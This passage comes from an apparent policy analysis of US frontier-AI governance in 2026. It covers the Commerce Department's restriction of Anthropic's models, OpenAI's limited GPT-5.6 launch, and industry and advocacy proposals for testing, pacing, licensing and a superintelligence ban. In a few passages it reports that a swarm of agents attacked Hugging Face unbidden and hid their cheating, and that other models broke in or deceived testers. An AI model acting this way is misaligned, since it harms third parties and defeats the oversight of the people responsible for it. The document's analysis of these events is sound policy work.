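On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing listed partners and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 American companies and agencies regained access this way (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but Fable stayed offline.

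The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. No official had issued a binding order to OpenAI, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for future models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after the limited release.

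The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable became publicly available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests.

*The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". Anthropic separately promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and to provide its own staff and computing power to help test them.

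The June 2 order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary testing process. In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework and declined to publish it, so outsiders can't tell which models are covered or how a developer satisfies the reviewers. At least five developers have agreements with CAISI, and the government tests their models before release. Whether a test can stop a release seems to depend on how officials react to the result. Rinehart told The Wall Street Journal that a frontier model is now considered secure "when the government says so." SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* reports a similar complaint from Ball, who would rather have government-certified auditors check each company against its own published safety framework.

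### Licensing, retaliation or a lack of rules

Critics on the right and the left agree that the voluntary system works like a licensing system. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* that the system may be worse than the drug-style approval that libertarians have long opposed. A formal agency must at least publish its reasons, act within powers that Congress has defined, and hear appeals. The White House had done none of this, he wrote, and it could use export controls or a supply-chain label against any AI company it wanted to punish.

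Some evidence suggests the directive was retaliation. The administration was already in court against Anthropic, and days after the directive it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and two weeks later officials asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration, to hold back GPT-5.6. The directive also lasted only 18 days. A desire to retaliate may have made officials quicker to use a drastic measure, but the security concern was probably real.

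The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, mainly objects that the president acquired this power without Congress. In its hypothetical example, an administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model and refuses the Democrats. Nothing in the published rules would prevent this. Still, the Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it asks Congress to allow temporary restrictions with public disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override.

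Others see an argument for regular oversight by people with technical knowledge. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a security research center at Georgetown University, told Axios that neither industry nor government should have full control. She wants a capable agency that follows companies' work closely, along with outside audits and legal liability. She also thinks release is a poor time for the main safety check, because companies are under heavy pressure to launch and will rush anything that delays them. Officials could instead assess each company's most capable models every quarter, including those it uses only internally.

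Some blame Anthropic for the directive. Yann LeCun, a longtime critic of the company's warnings, wrote that "One reaps what one sows." According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Adam Thierer, a defender of permissionless innovation, agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls but still called the directive a serious escalation in the politicization of AI. Two days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had asked for a government power to block unsafe models. But he wanted a statute with independent assessments and protection against political favoritism, so his request was not consent to the same power without those safeguards.

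### Would a narrow law have restrained officials?

Many of these commentators suggest that Congress could have avoided the improvisation by passing a limited law earlier. Transformer blamed legislators for ignoring years of proposals. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted in May that a government without a process would overreach in an emergency, and their prediction came true within three weeks. That fits the argument that a limited law passed calmly can prevent a sweeping reaction later, but it doesn't show that such a law would have stopped Lutnick's letter.

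The June 2 order is the closest thing to a test. It set up a defined, voluntary process and disclaimed licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power. The test is imperfect because an executive order is weaker than a statute and the agencies had not yet designed the process. Still, a statute that created a new procedure but left the old powers alone would have had the same weakness. A federal version of SB 53, for example, would have required Anthropic to publish its safety plans but left export law unchanged.

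Better information might have helped, but probably less than supporters of testing hope. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Officials had access to a good deal of evidence and still reacted to one company's report. A law that defined how serious a jailbreak must be before the government may act would have been more useful than another round of tests.

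To restrain officials, Congress would have to make its process exclusive, so that no agency could block a model by another route, or attach the same protections to every route. The Center for American Progress proposes the second approach, with disclosure and judicial review "regardless of the authority used". Either approach would have mattered in June. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, none of the other powers it examined that the administration might have tried, including economic sanctions, clearly supported the directive. Sanctions law has an exception for "informational materials" that could protect a model's answers. If Congress had closed the export route, officials would have had no obvious replacement.

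A slow or badly drafted exclusive process could leave the government unable to act in a real emergency. A short emergency power that expires unless a judge extends it would reduce that danger. But it would also give officials a firm legal basis that they lacked in 2026, and a vindictive administration might use that power more confidently than it would rely on a doubtful reading of export law.

Government purchasing is harder to restrain. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman argued in May that the government may not need a law to review models, because it can make cooperation a condition of selling to federal agencies. On June 5 Trump strengthened that leverage with a national security directive telling agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products, according to Chatham House. The leverage is limited, because a developer with few federal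 customers would have less to lose, and Anthropic kept growing after it lost its Pentagon work. But Congress can hardly require the government to buy from every developer, and no statute can easily stop an official from pressuring a company informally by telephone.

A narrow law would probably have made the dispute over Fable shorter and more open, and let Anthropic take its complaint to a judge. It would not have prevented the Mythos request, the GPT-5.6 delay or the Pentagon's blacklist unless Congress had also limited the older powers behind them.

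### A power that arose without an AI law

Officials gained more discretion over frontier models in these months than Biden's order, SB 53 or even the vetoed SB 1047 would have given them. They had no published standard when they decided that one model was too dangerous for the public and that another should wait. They acted before anyone had publicly shown that Fable had contributed to a harmful attack, so the control was pre-emptive, though it did not come from a pre-emptive statute. Critics of early regulation had feared that legislators would create such a power. Instead, the administration of a president who had promised to free AI from regulation found much of it in laws written for other purposes.

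The burden fell first on Anthropic and its customers, then on OpenAI. Small developers were not directly affected, since their models would not qualify as covered frontier models. Ordinary businesses may still be at a disadvantage, because the trusted partners can repair their software with the best models while everyone else waits. The partners in June were all American, and the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight".

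Incumbents did not design this system to keep rivals out. Some in the industry fought even the voluntary order, Anthropic objected to the directive, and Altman called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news". Amazon's warning about a flaw in the product prompted the directive, but Amazon did not necessarily ask for a worldwide ban. The risk of capture comes more from what happened afterwards. Large companies are now helping to write the standards, negotiating privately over releases, and helping to choose who gets early access. Chilson predicted that insiders would gain this advantage.

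The formal restriction lapsed in less than three weeks, but the government's practice of controlling model releases grew. Anthropic's commitments cover future models, the testing framework is in place, and the Commerce Department has never conceded that it misread the law. Because Legion dropped its suit, the next administration can send a similar letter to another developer and see whether anyone challenges it.

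## The 2026 plans for mandatory testing and a slower pace

While the Trump administration improvised its control over model releases, AI companies and advocacy groups published plans to write such control into law. The most ambitious plans came from Dario Amodei and would regulate his own company. In June 2026 he asked for the government to have the power to block the release of a dangerous model, and by the end of November he wanted officials to be able to stop a company from training one. Congress has not enacted any of these plans. The table lists them from the weakest official power to the strongest.

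| Plan | Strongest power it would give officials |
|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 29 | None, because the companies' promises are voluntary |
| Amodei's essay on pacing, September 12 | None at first, with legislation to follow |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2 | Test a model before release, without being able to stop it |
| Anthropic's framework, June 10 | Block a company's further releases and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use |
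| Blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation | Halt training, internal use or release for 72 hours, and for longer if a court agrees |
| Amodei's five principles, November 30 | Block training, internal use or release |

### Promises without a law behind them

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down. He argued that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability appears, in one country or worldwide.

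The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarizes the three steps he proposed. Companies would host embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with employee-like access. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

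Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Anthropic took the first step alone, offering evaluators desks, badges and company laptops. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can notice things that testers with only a finished model would miss, such as a safety check that engineers skipped during training. But because this access is voluntary, the companies can withdraw it.

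On September 29 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, NDTV Profit reported. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that a single company's retreat from its promises could endanger the public. The Accord gives officials no formal power over a model, but after the June directive against Anthropic, a company might hesitate to break a promise to the president.

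### A mandatory test with no veto

OpenAI's June blueprint would make frontier developers submit their models for testing before release to CAISI, the Commerce Department center that already tests models by agreement. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the blueprint, points out that CAISI could not block a release. A developer could also release its model if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed center would have little influence. A bad test result might still matter after release, because the blueprint would leave companies open to lawsuits over severe harms.

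The blueprint would take more power from the states than it would give to federal testers. Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", Congress would adopt the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state rules on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had worked out its methods, it could leave neither state nor federal rules in operation. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control over a model, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. CAISI would also develop its methods with the companies it tests, which gives the companies a chance to shape them.

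Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested an organization like FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, is funded by them, and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Amodei endorsed the idea in August. Industry money could buy expertise that a government office might struggle to afford, but a tester that depends on the largest developers for its budget has a reason to avoid upsetting them. The organization's power would depend mainly on whether a company could release a model without its approval.

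### A power to block releases

Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for the veto that OpenAI had left out. Amodei accepted much of the critics' theory. He cited Hayek on how regulators often lack the knowledge they need, and wrote that a detailed law from 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. For that reason, Anthropic had at first supported only transparency laws. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview persuaded Amodei that "the risks are clearly here". He now wanted an agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a model or reverse its release.

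The framework that accompanied the essay (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and get an independent evaluator to review it.

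Anthropic offered legislators a range of ways to enforce these duties. Under the strictest, an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. The framework also lists optional limits on the agency. Legislators could require it to sue instead of issuing orders itself, to treat equally capable models alike, and to submit to fast judicial review.

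Another of these limits would move much of the power from officials to evaluators. The agency could not act on its own opinion that a model was dangerous. It could act only if a report was missing, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the review had too little time or access, or the developer or evaluator found a significant catastrophic risk. If an evaluator called a model safe and officials disagreed, they could only challenge the review itself, for instance by arguing that the evaluator was unqualified. If Congress defined "qualified" loosely, officials would regain much of the discretion this limit takes away.

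### A power to stop training

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let the government intervene earlier. A regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's safety plan, and government examiners would check both the plan and the company's conduct. In an emergency, senior officials could halt training, internal use or release. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

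Under that procedure, the Commerce Department would have had to go before a judge by June 15 to keep Anthropic's models offline. In fact, no judge ever ruled on the department's restrictions. But ARI's blueprint does not remove officials' other powers, so they could still have used export law.

ARI's thresholds are 10^26 FLOP for a model and $100 million a year spent on training. One run of that size costs about $140 million at the chip prices used earlier, so a company that meets the compute threshold will usually meet the spending threshold too. Anthropic's compute threshold is ten times lower, but its financial test is much harder to meet. A startup that spends $150 million on a single large run and has $10 million in sales would be covered by ARI's plan but probably not by Anthropic's.

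In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as at release.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test and audit models. Officials could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society.
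- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Safety standards would rise with a model's capability, and officials could stop a company whose safeguards fell behind.

Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas. A company that followed every rule would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

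Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Researchers would use the time to study a new model before it helped build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, much shorter than the one he wants Congress to impose. It also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend).

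### What the July break-ins changed

The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) reports that Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. AI was speeding up the development of new AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. This was the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins the same month.

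These break-ins are harms that have already happened, so rules for containing models during tests or for reporting escapes are no longer "pre-emptive". The June plans would have done little about the break-ins. OpenAI's agents included an unreleased model, and a check at release comes too late for a model that escapes beforehand. Anthropic's framework also followed SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, which excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. ARI's plan and the November principles cover internal use, so they address the problems seen in July much better.

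Other parts of the plans remain pre-emptive. Nobody has used an AI model to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. Amodei's warning that rogue agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months is a forecast. His waiting period addresses a model that builds its successor without human involvement, which he says AI cannot yet do.

### Sacks and the "DMV for AI"

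David Sacks, by then a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, attacked the idea of a testing agency as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) summarizes his argument that models would queue for approval, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones that face no such delay, and only Anthropic could easily comply with the rules. Sacks also thought frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize".

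He had a good example from July. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of one kind of coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Moonshot planned to release the model's trained parameters within days, and American regulators had no direct way to stop it. A U.S. veto cannot keep a dangerous ability out of the world if a foreign developer publishes a model that has it.

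The length of the queue depends on the plan. OpenAI's plan has a deadline, and Anthropic's lets a company release a model unless the agency finds a violation. The November waiting period is the clearest delay in any of the plans. It would hold up work on the next model while the company sold the current one. Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a wait of two to three months delayed the next model by the same amount, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead, and the delay would recur with each major advance.

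Amodei's answer is to slow China as well, by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centers, and protecting American models from theft and copying. His plan therefore depends on export controls, which are hard to enforce and would also protect Anthropic from some of its cheapest competitors.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each must follow food safety and labor rules. The comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist. But it is weaker evidence about AI, where a newcomer needs hundreds of millions of dollars to challenge the leaders and a delayed model may be a company's only product.

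Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, objected that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it off. This is an unfair criticism of Anthropic's June framework, which has a section on safeguards against overreach. But those safeguards are optional, and they are more necessary under the November plan because its standard, "unacceptable risk to society", is much looser than the June framework's four violations.

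### The charge that the leaders want a cartel

Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver, which would let companies hold certain conversations about safety, drew the sharpest attacks. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to slow down might break that rule. Sacks replied to Amodei, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel," in a post that Townhall quotes.

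The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds an economic motive to the charge. Frontier companies spend enormous sums on training because they fear that a rival will overtake them. If they all slowed down together, each could spend less without losing its place. The magazine compares Amodei's plan with one that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression. Swope wanted trade associations to keep prices high, and his plan also exempted small firms, defined as those with fewer than 50 employees.

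The motive is plausible, and a private agreement about pace would be dangerous even if everyone were sincere. Executives who meet to discuss when it is safe to train a model could easily discuss release dates and prices too. But this criticism applies mainly to the voluntary part of the September plan. Amodei wrote in the same essay that regulation covering every American frontier company would be the most effective method. When Congress sets a limit, competitors don't need to agree on one among themselves, and voters can remove the legislators who set it.

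The companies have not behaved much like a cartel since September. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to pass it. The delay is only modest evidence of good faith, however, because Anthropic kept up smaller research projects and could advertise its caution to the new shareholders it gained by going public that month.

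The Townhall column, which its author Erick Erickson says was mostly the work of Anthropic's Claude, also argues that a company seeking protection from competitors would want audits and avoid liability. An audit costs a large company a small share of its revenue, while lawsuits cost it more as its products do more damage. The column criticizes the September essay for not mentioning product liability. But Anthropic had already said in its June framework that compliance should not bring immunity from lawsuits, and Amodei repeated the point in November.

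### Who pays the evaluators

The September plan named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator, and critics doubt METR's independence. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". According to The American Conservative, METR says it takes no money from AI companies but gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. The magazine also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

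These claims come from a magazine, and grant records and the contract would be better evidence. Amodei's November essay confirms that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but it does not establish the price or the terms. If the claims are accurate, the grant and the fee raise different problems. A foundation grant would give Anthropic no direct control over METR, although people who share funders and former colleagues may also share assumptions about which risks matter. A fee of $200 million a year would be a more ordinary conflict of interest, because the team earning it would have a strong reason to keep the client satisfied.

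The fullest version of this objection came from the left, in Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf accepted that Amodei believes what he writes but thought that companies should not set their own pace. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thought the voluntary version would look more like Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

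He also asked who would pay the evaluators' salaries. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator earning $80,000 for similar work at the next desk would probably apply for one of those jobs eventually. If the company's own funders raised the evaluator's pay to match, that would compromise the evaluator's independence in another way.

Karpf is right about the voluntary arrangement, but he overstates Amodei's faith in self-regulation. In the essay, Amodei wanted to pursue voluntary standards while Congress worked on a law. The proposed laws also address some of the money problem. ARI would send developers' fees through a fund controlled by the regulator, cap the share of an evaluator's income that can come from one developer, rotate the teams and restrict moves between evaluators and developers. In its June framework, Anthropic suggested pooled funding, cooling-off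 periods before evaluators can take industry jobs, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators.

None of these rules fixes the gap in pay. A cap on income from one client would also have little effect on a firm as large as Accenture, because even $200 million a year is a small part of its revenue. ARI's better safeguard is to have government examiners do evaluations from the start and keep a share of them permanently, so that officials can check an evaluator's findings against their own. The government would need to hire those examiners in the same expensive market.

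### Amodei's answer to the power-grab claim

In August, Amodei replied to critics on X that society doesn't have to choose between concentrating AI in a few hands through regulation and distributing it widely by avoiding regulation. He argued that fair institutions can disperse power. His example was courts, which may seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than a mob does, because a judge has to apply the same rules to everyone.

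His second argument was that Anthropic writes its proposals to burden the leading companies and spare their challengers. He cited the exemptions in SB 53 and federal testing that would be more rigorous for frontier models than for less advanced ones. Anthropic's revenue thresholds support his argument. According to PPC Land's *anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier ai models*, Anthropic's July 2025 plan would have covered companies with about $100 million in annual revenue. The 2026 framework raised the threshold to $500 million while adding much heavier duties.

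Finally, he argued that AI concentrates power even without regulation. Models improve predictably as developers use more computing power, so the companies with the most chips tend to lead. Releasing open-weight models helps, in his view, but it shifts some of the power to whoever owns the most hardware to run them.

The comparison with courts holds only if the institution is fair. In June the Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's models without a published standard or a hearing, and a new agency would answer to the same president. Amodei could say that this is why he wants a statute. The argument about computing power is also weaker than it might seem, because if AI already favors a few companies, rules that raise costs could make the concentration worse. To refute his critics, Amodei has to show that his rules would set the leaders back more than the companies trying to catch them, and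 whether they would depends on the kind of challenger.

### Three companies under the plans

Anthropic's and ARI's plans would both exempt a startup that has $20 million in revenue and trains only small models, so Amodei is right in this case. The startup might have to wait if an agency delayed a model that it buys from a larger company, but so would its competitors.

The second company is growing fast. It trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP, earns $450 million a year from AI and spends $700 million on research. Anthropic's framework doesn't cover it yet. The next year its revenue reaches $600 million, and it must have a safety framework, risk reports, an outside evaluation, and a security program that can withstand spies and disloyal employees. If all this costs $20 million a year, that is 3.3 percent of its revenue, compared with 0.03 percent for a company that earns $65 billion, roughly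 Anthropic's reported annual rate in August.

The timing in Anthropic's plan would make crossing the threshold harder for later entrants. The plan would give developers six months after the law's enactment to engage an evaluator. Companies already over the threshold would benefit from that period, but one that crossed it two years later would have no comparable grace period unless Congress added one. Khan compares the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth for startups entering the frontier, and the comparison fits Anthropic's plan too. A phased start or a public subsidy for the first evaluation would make entry easier.

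The third company publishes its models' parameters. It spends $1.5 billion a year on research, so it falls under Anthropic's framework as soon as it passes the compute threshold. It has the same formal duties as a closed developer, but safeguards count in the test for catastrophic risk. A closed developer can filter users' requests and cut off suspicious accounts, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. A closed model could therefore pass the test while an open one with identical abilities fails.

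The difference reflects a real risk, and it would also protect closed developers from some of their cheapest competition. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular dangers, but Anthropic's framework does not explain how an evaluator should weigh safeguards that users can remove. Open models also have defensive uses. The American Conservative notes that Hugging Face used one to analyze the July attack after restrictions on Claude hindered the work. If an American law stopped open-weight releases while Moonshot continued to publish its models, more of the open models available to American companies would be Chinese.

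### Would slowing the frontier preserve the leaders' rank?

A law that slowed every company equally would preserve their ranking. A company three months ahead before a 90-day delay would still be three months ahead after it. The leader would also keep selling the best model on the market during the delay while spending less on the next one.

Amodei says he wants to slow only the very best models and leave developers who are catching up unconstrained. Suppose the leader finishes a new generation every six months and a challenger finishes the equivalent model six months later. A three-month wait would stretch the leader's cycle to nine months, but the challenger would keep its six-month pace because its models don't advance the frontier.

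| Generation | Leader finishes | Challenger finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| Next | Month 9 | Month 12 |
| The one after | Month 18 | Month 18 |

The challenger catches up after two generations. From then on it has to wait too, so the rule helps companies catch up with the leader but makes it harder for any of them to build a lead. The example exaggerates the effect, because the leader could use the wait for other research.

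The effect on the challenger in this example depends heavily on the wording of the law. The November principles apply to companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News. If "near" included the challenger, it would also have to wait and would stay behind. The fifth principle raises a different problem, because when officials stop every company at a given level of capability until its safeguards are good enough, the first to satisfy them moves ahead. Anthropic and a few others have large, established safety teams, which would give them an advantage at that point even if they had lost their technical lead.

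Pacing could therefore narrow the gap in technology without narrowing the gap in sales or influence. Altman's and Elon Musk's support for the September essay doesn't show which effect they expected. A company might support pacing to keep its lead or to slow down the companies ahead of it.

### An incumbent's request for control over itself

A law that followed the November principles would give officials more discretion over developers than SB 1047 or the EU AI Act. Officials could stop a company's internal work on a model that no customer had used, and lengthen a waiting period when they thought it necessary. This discretion strongly supports the claim about the state, and the events of June strengthen that support by showing how quickly officials will act on disputed evidence. OpenAI's blueprint supports the claim only weakly. ARI's plan falls in between, because it includes broad power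 to set standards but a short time limit on emergency orders.

The costs would fall mostly on a handful of leading companies. The main danger to competition is to well-funded challengers and open-weight developers, because a revenue exemption does not protect them once they spend enough on research.

Anthropic's campaign is the clearest case of a leading developer asking for binding control since Altman's 2023 testimony. That makes capture more plausible, especially in the choice of evaluators and the treatment of open models. But Anthropic also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and wants to remain subject to lawsuits, and neither would help it much against competitors. Other leading companies have not rallied behind the plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and OpenAI's June blueprint left out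 the veto that Amodei wanted.

No law has passed, so official power has not grown yet, but Anthropic's requests have grown. It asked for published safety plans in 2025, a government veto over releases in June 2026 and one over training in November. Amodei can point to new evidence at each stage, while a critic can reply that an agency would find new evidence too. ARI takes the worry about growing powers most seriously, since its whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Until then, though, the safety standards could never fall below a level already set, and the regulator could add new categories of risk but not remove the original ones. Nine years is also a long time in AI. Nine years before these plans appeared, researchers had only just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

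## Proposals for a ban or an international halt

Dario Amodei's November principles would slow the leading developers, but he still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. Others want to forbid artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a national ban, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted an international one. Both bans would give governments more power than a licensing agency would have, and would do so before anyone has built ASI.

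### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It would ban ASI permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to file plans with the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

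The sponsors define ASI by what a system can do, and they changed the definition within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that models already on sale fit that description. The September 23 announcement, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The early summary also counted "undermining" the U.S. government as disempowerment, and an official could stretch that word to cover a chatbot that writes propaganda. The announcement mentions only overthrowing the government.

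The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. This part would give officials the most immediate discretion, because some existing models arguably qualify. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Almost any good language model can write a convincing lie, so officials would have to decide how much deception makes a system illegal.

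According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The company could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. SB 53, by contrast, provides only for fines.

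A board of scientific experts would advise the department. The sponsors' announcement mentions no time limit on the pause and no special court review of the department's orders, although companies could presumably still sue under ordinary administrative law. Because the pause would last until the department had rules in place, officials could prolong it by working slowly. That delay would hold up every advanced developer in the country at once, rather than one applicant at a time as under a licensing law.

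Sanders has proposed the cabinet-level department only as part of this bill. Representative Luz Rivas introduced a different bill in June to create a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence (wtfvote.us, 2026). Sanders's other major AI bill, published in March, would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026).

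### MIRI's draft agreement

An American ban would not stop a developer in another country. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They doubt that anyone will learn to control superintelligence before a company builds it. Their draft would commit the United States, China and as many other countries as possible to a halt that might last decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already offered a draft based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

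MIRI's draft sets its limits by training computation. The right column shows the estimated cost of a run, using the chip speed and price from the earlier EU example.

| Training computation | Rule | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Under $14,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
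| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from special exceptions | Over $1.4 million |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53, which triggers only publishing and reporting requirements. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the agreement would have forbidden training it. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The exceptions could cover uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

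To enforce these limits, governments would track the chips. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that inspectors could visit. Scher and colleagues chose that number because 16 H100s need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Private owners could keep their chips. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some declared computations to check that operators had told the truth. If they could not tell what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

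New chips would be fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Existing chips would be harder to track, especially in small clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find a data center with 10,000 chips, but they say clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

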